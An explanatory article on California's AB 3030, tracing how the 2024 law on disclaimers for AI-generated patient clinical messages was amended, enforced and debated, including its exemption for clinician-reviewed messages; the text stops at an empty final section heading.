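# The legislative debate over California's AB 3030 on AI-generated patient messages

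## What AB 3030 proposed and how it became law

Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030) is a California law about messages that health care providers send to patients using generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, audio or video. Since 1 January 2025, it has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to attach a disclaimer to any AI-generated message about a patient's health, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The disclaimer must come with instructions for reaching a person.

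Lisa Calderon, a Democrat from City of Industry, wrote the bill as a member of the State Assembly, the lower house of California's Legislature. She also sponsored it herself, whereas many California bills have an outside group as sponsor.

### How AI-drafted messages worked in 2024

Patients of large health systems write to their doctors through a patient portal, a website or app connected to their electronic health record. The number of these messages rose steeply during the pandemic. Primary care physicians at UC San Diego Health were getting three to four times as many as before, according to Christopher Longhurst, the system's chief medical officer, in UC San Diego Today's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot*. In April 2023 Epic Systems, which makes the widely used MyChart portal, announced that UC San Diego Health would be among the first to try replies drafted by GPT-4, OpenAI's language model.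 *Automating Patient Communication with AI* describes a five-week pilot that UCLA Health ran that autumn. When Calderon presented AB 3030 to the Assembly Health Committee on 9 April 2024, she said pilots were under way across the state and gave San Diego as her example, according to the transcript in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Assembly Standing Committee on Health* (2024).

Six days after that hearing, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues published a study of the San Diego pilot, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024). The model drafted replies to four kinds of message: refills, test results, paperwork and general questions. It used the patient's message and medical history, and usually produced a draft in under a minute. If no draft was ready after four minutes, the doctor saw only the patient's message. Otherwise, the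 doctor saw the message with the draft and clicked either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". No reply reached the patient until the doctor sent it. By default, the reply ended with a disclosure that software had generated part of the message and that the doctor, identified by name, had reviewed and edited it.

Physicians edited some drafts much more than others, but both of the following replies had the same line at the bottom. One patient wrote that their knee had stopped hurting but their elbow still hurt. The draft suggested a possible x-ray or physical therapy referral. The physician kept only the opening sentence about the knee, explained that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without an acute injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. In another exchange, the physician kept the draft's pleasantries and much of its wording, but added a concern about the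 strength of a prescription and changed the advice on lab tests.

The drafts did not save time. Fifty-two physicians volunteered, and the researchers turned the feature on immediately for 25 randomly chosen physicians and three weeks later for the rest. They also compared the volunteers with 70 colleagues who did not participate. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with a 21.8% increase in reading time, no significant change in the time spent replying, and replies that were 17.9% longer. The extra reading time presumably includes reading the draft itself. With or without a draft, a typical message took only roughly half a minute to read and a minute to answer. Other live pilots had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians seldom used the drafts, nearly always edited them when they did, and saved time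 only inconsistently.

Before any state law required it, UC San Diego Health was telling patients about the use of AI in messages that a doctor had already checked. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, members of the health system's AI governance committee debated whether the notice was necessary, since doctors use other documentation shortcuts and the mention of AI might worry patients. They chose to disclose partly because an AI-assisted reply may not sound like the patient's usual doctor.

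### What the enacted text requires

As enacted, *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. Health facilities, such as hospitals, nursing facilities and hospices, admit patients for 24 hours or longer. Clinics treat people who stay for less time. A physician's office is a solo practice, and a group practice has two or more physicians in a partnership or corporation. The law does not cover health insurers or software companies. If a reply begins as a draft in MyChart, the health system is responsible for complying, not Epic or OpenAI.

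When one of these providers uses generative AI to produce a written or verbal communication about patient clinical information, the communication must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it. The law leaves the wording open but fixes the placement:

- In letters, emails and other occasional messages, the disclaimer appears prominently at the beginning.
- In continuous online exchanges, such as chat-based telehealth, it stays prominently on display throughout.
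- In audio, the patient hears it at the start and again at the end.
- In video, it stays prominently on display throughout.

When legislative staff proposed these rules, they interpreted them as treating patient portal messages like letters and emails. Under that reading, UC San Diego's line at the end of the reply would be in the wrong place for any message that needed a disclaimer.

The communication must also give clear instructions for contacting a human health care provider, an employee of the facility or practice, or another "appropriate person". A front-desk telephone number would seem to satisfy this requirement, since the person who answers need not be a clinician.

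"Patient clinical information" means information relating to a patient's health status, excluding administrative matters such as appointment scheduling and billing. The law therefore covers an AI-written explanation of a blood test but not an AI-written appointment reminder. Some messages mix clinical and administrative matters. One of the San Diego replies dealt with a lab bill, a prescription, three vaccines and a trip to Thailand. The law has no separate rule for mixed messages, but a reply that discusses a drug dose pertains to the patient's health whatever else it covers, so the safer reading is that the whole message needs the disclaimer.

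Under the human-review exemption, a communication needs neither the disclaimer nor the contact instructions if a human licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it. "Health care provider" here includes anyone licensed or certified under the part of state law that governs the health professions, including nurses, pharmacists, and physicians.

### From introduction to signature

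A California bill normally goes through one or more policy committees, an appropriations committee that considers its cost, and a vote of the full house, then repeats these steps in the other house. No one voted against AB 3030 at any stage. The dates and tallies below come from the legislative history in Plural Policy's *AB 3030*.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Calderon introduces the bill | none |
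| 9 April | Assembly Health Committee | 16–0 |
| 23 April | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 10–0 |
| 8 May | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 15–0 |
| 20 May | Assembly floor | 71–0 |
| 26 June | Senate Health Committee | 11–0 |
| 15 August | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 |
| 30 August | Senate floor | 40–0 |
| 31 August | Assembly floor, accepting the Senate's amendments | 75–0 |
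| 28 September | Governor Gavin Newsom signs the bill | none |

The first committee vote is sometimes reported as 13–0, the count when the chair, Mia Bonta, announced the result during the hearing. At the end of that day, she let members add their votes to bills that had already passed, which probably accounts for the three additional votes in the final count. Members of both parties supported the bill. In the Privacy Committee, seven Democrats and three Republicans voted for it and one Democrat was absent, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*.

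AB 3030 may have been most at risk on 5 August, when the Senate Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file, where the committee holds bills with a cost to the state until it decides which may proceed. An earlier bill by Senator Dodd, which would have made state agencies disclose their use of generative AI to the public, had stalled on the same file, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024). Calderon's bill came off the file ten days later. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, as Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2024) confirms.

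The bill's text changed more than the lopsided votes suggest. Legislators amended it six times, and the largest expansion came in April. The version of 11 April, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), applied only to responses that reached patients "through an online interface or via telephone". Before the hearing on 23 April, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), the analysis that legislators receive before they vote. They argued that online messages and telephone calls were examples of written and verbal communication, and that the bill should cover both of these broader categories. Calderon agreed, and the version of 25 April covered both.

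In practice, the amendments extended the bill to paper communications, such as letters written by software and mailed by a hospital. They also introduced rules for placing the disclaimer in each medium. The earlier text required a disclaimer but did not specify where in a message, or when in a call, it should appear.

The committee's staff also replaced the definition of generative AI. The earlier one described a tool that uses machine learning to generate content, often in response to a user's prompt. The new one, "artificial intelligence that can generate derived synthetic content", adapts a definition from President Biden's executive order on AI. Staff left out the order's reference to emulating the "structure and characteristics of input data", reasoning that a system can take in text and produce a picture. Health Committee staff had asked whether a reply assembled by fixed, programmed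 rules should require the same notice. Under the enacted wording it most likely does not, even if a patient would find it hard to distinguish from a reply written by generative AI.

Calderon's amendments of 18 June narrowed the bill again, this time by subject, limiting it to patient clinical information and so excluding scheduling and billing messages. The April version had called for instructions "permitting a patient to communicate with a human health care provider"; the amended bill also allowed contact with an employee or another appropriate person. The amendments of 27 June added the human-review exemption. *Legislative Analysis* (2024), by staff of the Medical Board of California, which licenses and disciplines physicians, lists all of these among the changes since the board's previous meeting.

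The last amendment, on 15 August, was technical. The operative text of the law Newsom signed differs from the California Legislature's 27 June print of *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) in a single phrase. The enforcement provisions now refer to a "licensed health facility", the term the law defines, instead of a "licensed health care facility". The summary at the head of the bill had mentioned only a human health care provider as the patient's contact, and it now added employees and other appropriate persons, as the operative text already did. Neither change affected who must disclose what. Nor did the changes win over the California Hospital Association and California Medical Association, which had declared themselves neutral three days earlier in *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), a letter to the committee's chair.

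## The case for telling patients, and the dispute over penalties

Supporters of AB 3030 argued mainly that telling patients when AI had written a message would protect their trust in their doctors and alert them to possible mistakes. Calderon mentioned both arguments in her statement for the April committee hearings. She expanded on the argument about trust in a fact sheet, and legislative staff developed the one about accuracy.

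### Trust between patients and providers

Calderon wrote in the fact sheet, which staff of the Medical Board of California quoted in their May 2024 analysis, that patients often need months to trust a provider. She thought generative AI could help clinicians personalize care, but she worried that patients would "struggle to understand who they are communicating with" and how providers were using their information, and that this would deter some from getting care they needed.

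This harm could occur even if the AI made no mistakes. A patient who learns that software wrote a kind and accurate reply might wonder which earlier replies came from the doctor. The passage gives no example of a patient who avoided care for this reason, so it is best read as a prediction.

Calderon made a shorter version of the argument to the Senate Health Committee on 26 June, calling AB 3030 "a good governance bill". Aaron Bone, the Medical Board's chief of legislation and public affairs, testified alongside her. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Health* (2024), he said the bill would make clear to patients whether they were dealing with a person or a software program, and how to reach a person if they wanted one, which would help them make decisions about their care. For instance, a patient who knows that software wrote the explanation of a test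 result can ask for the doctor's own view before acting on it.

The Medical Board's staff recommended supporting AB 3030 because it would make patients more aware of how they receive care and because it fitted national guidance on AI in clinical practice. The Federation of State Medical Boards, the national body for the agencies that license physicians, published that guidance in April 2024. The guidance recommends requiring physicians to "maintain transparency about the use of AI in healthcare".

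AB 3030 is narrower than the guidance, which concerns the use of AI throughout clinical practice, because the bill covers only messages to patients. Under the bill, a doctor who consults an AI system about a diagnosis and then explains the result in person does not have to give the patient a disclaimer. The June amendments narrowed the bill further by exempting messages that a provider had reviewed, but the Board continued to support it.

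In *Health care services* (2024), staff of the Assembly Health Committee compared AB 3030 with two more precedents. The first was the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles. Under two of these, people should know when an automated system is in use and should have access to a human alternative. The second was the American Medical Association's AI principles of November 2023, which call for disclosure when AI directly affects patient care. The staff thought the bill broadly matched both, but they doubted that patients would necessarily find the notice useful.

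### Skepticism about invented facts

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were more concerned about what an AI-written message might get wrong. A language model composes text one word or symbol at a time, and the result can be fluent but false. In *Health care services* (2024), staff wrote that such an error is amusing when a chatbot misspells "Berenstain Bears" but deadly serious when a medical assistant tells an elderly patient to swallow thirty tablets of Tylenol. They acknowledged that nothing like the Tylenol case had yet happened.

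A disclaimer would not correct the advice about the tablets, but the staff argued that patients who knew AI had written it could "apply an appropriate degree of skepticism" and might check it before following it. They made the same argument about requests for information, since a patient may want to know who is asking before describing a symptom or a medical history.

The argument relies heavily on the contact instructions that accompany the disclaimer. A dose of thirty tablets might strike most people as wrong, but a patient is unlikely to notice a dose that is slightly too high or a missing warning about another drug. General skepticism helps with such errors only if it leads the patient to ask someone who knows the answer.

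The two reasons for disclosure are also in some tension. Calderon wanted the disclaimer to preserve confidence, and the Privacy Committee's staff wanted it to make patients more careful. Both can happen if patients learn to rely on what their doctor writes and double-check what software writes. But a disclaimer could also lower a patient's opinion of the doctor who chose to use the software.

The staff described two further risks, bias and memory, that a disclaimer does much less to address. Their example of bias was a 2007 algorithm that estimated whether women who had had a cesarean could safely give birth vaginally. It gave Black and Latino patients lower chances of success than white patients, and doctors performed more cesareans on them as a result. A patient reading a single message cannot detect such a pattern, even with a disclaimer. The staff's concern about memory was that developers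 cannot reliably remove a patient's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A disclaimer comes too late to prevent this, because the system has already processed the patient's information by the time it produces a message.

The Legislature cited these concerns in its case for the bill until the end. *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare* (Metnick, Spinelli and Watson, 2024) reports that the Senate floor analysis of 19 August cited bias, invented facts and the retention of patient data. AB 3030 addresses invented facts most directly, though it does not regulate what AI-written messages contain or what data is used to train the models.

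### Who supported the bill

AB 3030 had few formal supporters, and they declared their support late. Neither Assembly committee had any registered support or opposition on file in April, and the Medical Board's staff found none when they prepared for the Board's meeting on 23 May.

The Medical Board was therefore the first organization known to have backed the bill. At the Senate hearing on 26 June, after Bone had spoken, the committee's chair, Richard Roth, asked for other witnesses in support, and nobody came forward. The next two speakers represented the hospital and medical associations, which were dropping their opposition after the latest amendments.

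ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, wrote to Calderon on 29 July. The group supported AB 3030 "with the addition of the recent amendments" because it matched the association's own AI principles, which also favor transparency. But ATA Action (2024) considered some definitions too broad and singled out "patient clinical information", the term that determines which messages need a disclaimer. It wanted policymakers to clarify the term in regulations implementing the law. The Legislature did not change the definition, and AB 3030 does not direct any agency to write such regulations.

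The Medical Board of California's updated analysis for a meeting on 22 August listed one other supporter, Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group that campaigns on privacy and surveillance. The analysis does not give the group's reasons. Its list of supporters is incomplete because it omits ATA Action, perhaps because the trade group had addressed its letter to Calderon rather than to a committee.

No patient group or technology company is on that list, and none spoke about AB 3030 at the Senate hearing. One patient advocate, the consumer group Health Access California, spoke for at least four other bills that afternoon, on subjects such as insurers' provider directories and toxic chemicals in IV bags. Calderon's turn came near the end of a long session, after Roth had begun asking speakers to be brief, which may partly explain why no such group spoke about the bill. Still, the surviving arguments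 for telling patients come almost entirely from a legislator, legislative staff and a regulator.

A later bill helps explain the technology companies' absence. In 2026 Mia Bonta, who had chaired the Assembly Health Committee's hearing on AB 3030, proposed AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association. It would prohibit health providers from basing a clinical decision solely on the output of a decision-support system and would apply the state's medical privacy law to health chatbots. An analysis for the Medical Board of California's May 2026 meeting lists Epic, Kaiser Permanente, the technology trade group TechNet and ATA Action among the opponents, with a caution that recent amendments may have changed the list. AB 3030 had required much less of the industry, since providers could keep using the same products.

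### How the penalties changed

An early version of AB 3030, dated 21 March, required providers to include a disclaimer in AI-written patient messages but set no penalty for omitting it. That version, which the Assembly Health Committee considered on 9 April, also protected providers from professional discipline and from civil and criminal liability for failing to comply.

Calderon told the committee's staff that she had left out the "teeth" on purpose. She wanted to signal to the market that the state expected providers to disclose their use of AI, while avoiding both under-regulation and overregulation. This was a cautious approach to a technology that many health systems were still testing. However, a signal works best on organizations that already want to comply. UC San Diego Health already disclosed its use of AI, but a provider that preferred not to would have had little reason to change.

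The staff of the Assembly Committee on Health raised several objections to the shield from civil and criminal liability:

- It was unnecessary, because the bill created no specific civil or criminal consequence.
- It could confuse the question of liability for other conduct. If an AI-written message without a disclaimer gave dangerous advice, for example, a hospital might argue that the shield covered the injury too.
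- A blanket exemption would set a bad precedent when AI regulation was just beginning.
- Separate liability rules for each AI requirement would create a patchwork that conflicted with broader frameworks.

Calderon gave up part of the protection. The 11 April version, the California Legislature's *Health care services* (2024), no longer mentioned civil liability. It still protected providers from losing a license or certification solely for failing to disclose. It also stated that Section 1290 of the Health and Safety Code, which makes certain violations infractions or misdemeanors, did not apply.

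Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted to remove these protections as well. They saw no reason to give them to AI communication tools in particular, since patients should treat AI-written messages with more caution than messages from human providers. They also argued that the exemptions would encourage providers to adopt the technology to the detriment of patient safety, and would undermine the bill's purpose of making patients aware of it. Calderon agreed to the committee's amendments, and the 25 April version of the bill no longer included the protections.

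Their removal had a large effect because the bill's requirements were to become part of the chapter of California law on licensing health facilities, and violating that chapter is a crime. The Health Committee's staff had been right that the bill's own text created no crime, but its placement in that chapter would have. According to the summary of the 18 June version, a violation of the disclosure rules "would be a crime". In three months, the bill had gone from attaching no legal consequence to a provider's omission of the disclaimer to making it a criminal offense.

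The amendments of 27 June settled the dispute over penalties. They moved the requirements into a new chapter on AI in health care services, and the bill's summary no longer described a violation as a crime. The 27 June version of *Health care services* (California Legislature, 2024) also specified for the first time who would enforce the law.

| Version (2024) | Professional or licensing discipline | Civil liability | Criminal liability |
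|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Shielded | Shielded | Shielded |
| 11 April | Shielded if failure to disclose is the only ground | No shield | Section 1290 does not apply |
| 25 April and 18 June | No shield | No shield | A violation would be a crime, according to the 18 June summary |
| 27 June | Enforcement through facility and clinic licensing and the medical boards | No shield | The summary no longer mentions a crime |

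### What a violation can lead to

For licensed health facilities and clinics, AB 3030 relies on the existing enforcement provisions of the licensing system, which the State Department of Public Health runs. A physician who violates the law falls under the jurisdiction of the Medical Board or, for osteopathic physicians, the Osteopathic Medical Board of California.

Duane Morris points out that AB 3030 sets no penalty of its own. Wrigley (2024) writes in *California AB 3030*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, that for facilities and clinics, existing provisions may allow civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and the suspension or revocation of certain permits. AB 3030 does not indicate how large the penalty for a missing disclaimer should be.

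A physician can now face discipline for leaving out a required disclaimer. The same guide says the bill exempts providers from licensing consequences if they merely fail to provide one, but that is out of date. Wrigley took the point from the Privacy Committee's analysis, where staff described the exemption and recommended deleting it.

Group practices have the same duty to disclose, but the enforcement clauses name only licensed facilities, licensed clinics and physicians. Enforcement against a group practice without a clinic license would presumably have to go through its individual doctors. The clauses also do not mention the boards that discipline nurses and pharmacists.

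AB 3030 also does not give patients a right to sue over a missing disclaimer. But because the Legislature removed the shield from civil liability, the law does not block claims patients could bring on other grounds, such as negligence. Metnick and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Sheppard Mullin, warn that AB 3030 does little to reduce the liability risks providers take on when they use generative AI in care.

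For physicians, enforcement will probably begin with complaints. The Medical Board of California based its August cost estimate on complaints about its licensees and expected the cost to be minor. But a patient who receives an AI-written message without a disclaimer may have no reason to suspect that software wrote it, so may never complain. Violations are more likely to be discovered through an employee, an inspection or an error serious enough to make someone ask where the message came from.

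## Objections from doctors and hospitals, and the exemption for human review

The first known objection to AB 3030 from doctors came from the California Radiological Society. Before the April 2024 hearing in the Assembly Health Committee, the society wrote to ask whether disclosure was necessary even when a provider had approved the AI-generated material. It was still studying the bill and did not formally oppose it.

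### The radiologists' examples and the AMA's principles

The society gave several examples of how clinicians use AI, which staff summarized in the Assembly Health Committee's analysis:

- AI can sort scans by urgency. If it detects a possible brain hemorrhage on a CT scan, for example, it can move that scan up for immediate review.
- It can draft a preliminary imaging report by identifying common findings, which a radiologist then often reviews and finalizes.
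- It can write part of a clinical note that a human signs.
- It can start an email that a physician then edits and completes.

The March version of the bill covered only AI-generated responses that providers used to communicate with patients online or by telephone. It did not cover sorting scans, which produces no message to a patient, and it covered imaging reports and clinical notes only if they reached the patient as part of such a response. It applied most clearly to the email. If AI had generated a reply to a patient, the duty to disclose remained even after the physician edited it. The bill did not specify how much rewriting would make the reply the physician's own work.

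In the same analysis, staff quoted the American Medical Association (AMA), whose principles supported both the bill and part of the radiologists' complaint. The AMA wanted disclosure, and it wanted patients to be able to request further review by a licensed clinician. But it thought disclosure should add to what physicians and patients know without creating "unnecessary administrative burden". It also thought AI should not generate communications on a physician's behalf without that physician's "consent and final review".

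The AMA treated disclosure and review as separate safeguards. Under its principles, a physician would check an AI-drafted reply before sending it and would also disclose the use of AI if it had directly affected the patient's care. The radiologists were asking whether review made disclosure unnecessary. The Health Committee's staff compared the bill with the AMA's principle on disclosure but not with its principle on final review. At that stage, AB 3030 did not require a clinician to review messages, and it did not relieve providers of any duty if a clinician did so.

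### How the rule on reviewed messages changed

The bill's early versions let providers tell patients that a clinician had reviewed an AI-generated message, but required the AI disclaimer either way. The 11 April text, reproduced on LegiScan, kept the March rule. It said that a provider who had reviewed an online response "may indicate" that AI had generated it and a human had reviewed it.

The amendments of 25 April required the disclaimer on written communications to say that generative AI had produced the message and that a human had reviewed it. The Privacy Committee's staff, who proposed the new text, gave no specific reason for this change. It may have helped patients by making the label more accurate, but it did not address the objection of providers who opposed labeling reviewed messages at all.

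Calderon made a different concession on 18 June by limiting the bill to patient clinical information, which excluded scheduling and billing messages. Plural Policy's history lists these changes as the author's own amendments, made eight days before the Senate Health Committee heard the bill. They did not resolve the radiologists' objection, because an imaging report or an email about a patient's symptoms concerns the patient's health. The amended bill still required the label on written messages that a person had reviewed.

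The amendments of 27 June replaced the label with the human-review exemption, which waives both the disclaimer and the contact instructions.

Suppose a patient asks through a portal whether a slightly low potassium result is a problem. The clinic's software drafts a reply suggesting another test in two weeks. A registered nurse checks the draft against the patient's chart, changes "two weeks" to "one week", and sends it. The table shows what each version of the bill would have required the clinic to include in the reply.

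| Version (2024) | AI disclaimer | Mention of human review | Instructions for reaching a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Required | Optional | Required |
| 25 April | Required at the beginning | Required | Required |
| 27 June | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Under the March version, the clinic would probably have chosen to mention the nurse's review, since the patient was going to learn about the AI anyway. Under the April version, the reply would have opened with a statement that generative AI had produced it and a human had reviewed it, but the clinic would not have had to name the nurse or explain her changes. Under the June version, which became law, the clinic can send the nurse's reply without mentioning AI.

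Under the June version, the disclaimer requirement depends on who approves the draft. The clinic would have to include the disclaimer and contact instructions if the software sent the reply automatically, or if only a receptionist with no health care license or certification checked it. The limit to clinical information would not exempt the clinic in either case, because a potassium result relates to the patient's health status.

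The April labeling rule for reviewed messages applied only to written communications, but the exemption that replaced it in the California Legislature's 27 June text applies to any "communication". The exemption would seem to cover a phone call in which the clinic's software read the patient a script that the nurse had approved. It seems unlikely to cover a live conversation between a patient and an AI system, since no one can read the system's answers before the patient hears them.

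An August analysis by staff of the Medical Board of California lists the new exemption among the recent amendments, but its description of the bill's requirements still includes the old rule that a reviewed message must carry a label mentioning the review. Staff probably kept that passage from their May analysis of the 25 April version. They also described the exemption as covering "written communications", although the bill's text contains no such restriction. A clinic relying on the analysis might label messages that the bill exempted.

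### How the hospital and medical associations became neutral

The California Hospital Association at first took no position on AB 3030. Its representative, Vanessa Gonzalez, told the Assembly Health Committee at its April hearing that the association was concerned about a proposed amendment to remove the language protecting hospitals and providers from civil and criminal liability, according to the CalMatters Digital Democracy transcript. She did not mention messages that clinicians had reviewed.

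Opposition seems to have emerged later, since Medical Board of California staff had still found none when preparing for the Board's May meeting. By then, the April amendments had extended the bill to all written and verbal communications, removed the remaining protections for providers, and made the label on reviewed messages mandatory. Any of these changes could have worried hospitals.

By 26 June, the hospital association opposed the bill but was ready to drop its opposition. Calderon presented the bill to the Senate Health Committee that day and thanked the committee's staff for helping to "strike a balance and address opposition's concerns". She accepted all of the committee's amendments and called the work "a heavy lift". She then said AB 3030 required disclosure when a licensed health care professional had not reviewed the communication. The exemption was therefore part of the agreement,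 although it did not appear in the bill's published text until the next day.

Mark Farouk told the senators that the hospital association would drop its opposition because of the amendments Calderon had accepted. Brandon Marchy of the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, echoed his comments and said his group was neutral. The committee's chair, Richard Roth, replied "Excellent work" to Farouk, and no senator had a question or comment about the bill, according to the CalMatters transcript. The committee did not yet have enough members present to vote, so it approved the bill 11–0 later.

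Neither representative explained what his association had objected to. In a joint letter of 12 August to Anna Caballero, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, the California Hospital Association and California Medical Association wrote that they understood patients' wish to know whether messages "really came from those providers or were generated by AI". They thanked Calderon for productive discussions and "the most recent amendment", and said they were neutral on the bill as amended on 27 June.

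The letter describes two kinds of message, one from a provider and one from AI. The nurse's potassium reply is both, because software wrote most of it and the nurse corrected and sent it. The April version would have required disclosing both contributions to the patient. The exemption treats the reply as the nurse's for disclosure purposes, which fits the associations' description better.

The exemption for human review may not have been the only reason they dropped their opposition. The same amendments moved the bill's requirements out of a chapter where violating them would have been a crime. The hospital association had raised criminal liability in April, so this change probably mattered to it too. Limiting the bill to clinical information had not been enough by itself, since the association was still withdrawing its opposition eight days after Calderon added that limit.

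The associations' neutral position meant that they would neither oppose nor endorse the bill. The California Hospital Association kept that position through the bill's passage. Its summary of the law, *AB 3030 (Calderon, D-City of Industry)*, says providers need a disclaimer only if a message concerns clinical information and no medical professional has reviewed it. Calderon had added both limits in June.

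Around the same time, the medical association sponsored SB 1120, the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", to set limits on how health plans use AI and give humans more control over it. The bill passed the Senate Health Committee on 10 April 2024, according to the California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI…* (2024). Physicians could consistently support both SB 1120 and an exemption for messages they had reviewed, since both gave weight to a clinician's judgment. But health plans' use of AI is a separate issue from patient messages, so the association's support for SB 1120 does not explain why it had objected to AB 3030.

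### The case for exempting reviewed messages

The best argument for the exemption is that a clinician who approves a message takes responsibility for it. The nurse in the potassium example is as responsible for the advice to repeat the test in a week as if she had typed it herself. Clinicians already use templates and other shortcuts without telling patients. On this view, what matters to the patient is that a qualified person has judged the advice right for them.

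The Privacy Committee's argument for caution is also weaker when a clinician has reviewed the message. Its staff wanted patients to know when a provider was "not directly involved in crafting the directions they receive", but the nurse was directly involved, because she checked the chart and changed the advice. The staff's April amendments still required the label on reviewed messages.

Patients might also learn very little from a label on every AI-assisted message. UC San Diego Health's standard disclosure showed that software had been involved, but not whether the medical advice came from the software or the doctor. The April version of AB 3030 would have had the same weakness, because its required wording did not distinguish between light and heavy editing.

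The Health Committee's staff warned of "notification fatigue", in which people ignore notices they see too often. They also pointed out that the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights recommends matching a notice to the level of risk. If most portal replies carried an AI label, patients might ignore it on the few that no clinician had checked. The exemption limits the mandatory disclaimer to unreviewed messages, so patients who see it have a stronger reason to call the clinic before following the advice.

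The argument about burden is less convincing for portal messages. UC San Diego's system added its disclosure by default, so doctors did not have to write one each time. The radiologists' examples are harder to resolve, since a physician might use AI for only the first line of an email, or a radiologist might rewrite most of a preliminary report. Without an exemption, staff would have to decide how much AI-written text made a message "generated" by AI and would need records of where the text came from. The exemption lets them avoid that question whenever a licensed or certified clinician has read the final version.

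The exemption also gives providers a reason to have clinicians review messages. Under the April version, a clinic that paid a nurse to check every AI draft would still have had to disclose the AI, just like a clinic that sent the drafts unreviewed. Under the enacted version, only the clinic with the nurse can leave out the disclaimer. This incentive helps patients only if the nurse reads carefully enough to catch mistakes.

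Under the exemption, patients may not be told that AI generated a message their clinician reviewed. Calderon had argued that patients needed to know who they were communicating with, and some would want to know about the AI even if they trusted the nurse's judgment. Reviewed messages also do not have to include instructions for contacting a person. The patient in the potassium example could presumably reply to the nurse, but the law does not guarantee the further clinical review that the AMA's principles recommend.

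Later disputes suggest that hospitals still see clinicians' involvement as a central safeguard. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), a June letter about a different bill, the California Hospital Association wrote that AI saves lives when providers use it appropriately, "with clinicians at the forefront". The association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

Unions have been more worried about what happens to the clinician when the AI is wrong. In 2026 the California Nurses Association and the Labor Federation co-sponsored another health care AI bill. According to staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would prevent a defendant that had developed, modified or used an AI tool from avoiding liability by arguing that a health care worker should have overridden it. Under such a rule, if a nurse approved a draft with a dangerous error, the clinic could not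 defend itself by arguing that she should have caught it. The hospital and medical associations opposed the bill.

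## Whether disclosure is enough, and what the exemption leaves

Under AB 3030, each AI-written clinical message must either carry a notice to the patient or be reviewed by a clinician. Legislative staff questioned the notice before the bill's first hearing in April 2024. The California Nurses Association criticized reliance on clinician review in 2026, during the debate over a different bill.

### Doubts about the notice

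A notice does not make a message more accurate. In principles quoted in the Assembly Health Committee's April 2024 staff analysis, the American Medical Association acknowledged that transparency does not necessarily make an AI tool "accurate, secure, or fair", but said it is hard to build trust while hiding how a tool works.

The staff wrote that it was "not self-evident" that patients would find AB 3030's disclaimer useful and meaningful. Besides notification fatigue, they mentioned patients' limited attention and how differently people might react to the same disclosure. They also cited a briefing paper for an Assembly hearing on AI that February, which presented disclosure and digital watermarks as stopgaps against short-term harm.

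The staff took their standard from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which calls for explanations that are technically valid, meaningful and useful. AB 3030's disclaimer explains very little. Patients learn that generative AI produced the message, but not what information the system used or how often it makes errors in such messages.

More detailed disclosure might not help patients. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) cites the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who argued that mere disclosure would mean little to patients, while a full account of the technology and its risks might overwhelm them. Blumenthal-Barby was writing about medical AI in general, not AB 3030. Other ethicists cited in the paper think providers owe patients full disclosure out of respect for their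 autonomy, regardless of how it affects their satisfaction.

Despite their own doubts, the Health Committee's staff warned against "paralysis by analysis", arguing that the first attempts to regulate generative AI would be imperfect but that doing nothing was risky too. After Newsom signed the bill, Wang wrote in *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities* that the required contact instructions should help patients avoid "doom loops". These instructions are probably the best reply to the criticism, since patients who doubt a message can ask a person about it.

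### How patients react to disclosure

In late 2023, Cavalier and colleagues surveyed members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Of the 2,511 members invited, 1,455 responded. The surveys measured their reactions to three hypothetical exchanges, about a medication refill, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. The researchers randomly varied whether a physician or GPT-3.5 had written the reply. They also varied whether the reply was attributed to a human, to AI or to no one, so some attributions were false.

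Respondents preferred the AI's replies to the physicians' by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. But a label naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a label naming a human, and by 0.09 points compared with no label. With the AI label, 78% of responses indicated satisfaction, compared with 81% with no label. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who wrote the reply. Subtracting the 0.09-point drop from the 0.30-point preference suggests that a labeled AI reply would still have scored about 0.2 points higher than an unlabeled human one.

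These results suggest that disclosure does little harm to patients' satisfaction. They do not show that disclosure makes patients more careful, which is why the Privacy Committee wanted it. Physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy, so respondents had no serious errors to catch. The survey also did not test whether respondents would follow the advice or call the clinic first. The respondents were older and better educated than the members who did not reply, and patients' attitudes may have changed since 2023.

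The researchers then asked respondents to rank five disclosure statements, and 893 did. The statement that "Dr. T." had written the message "with the support of automated tools" was the most popular, with 33% of first choices. That wording suits messages that a doctor has reviewed and edited, which AB 3030 exempts from its notice requirement. It would be misleading on the unreviewed messages that must carry a notice.

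### What the exemption removes

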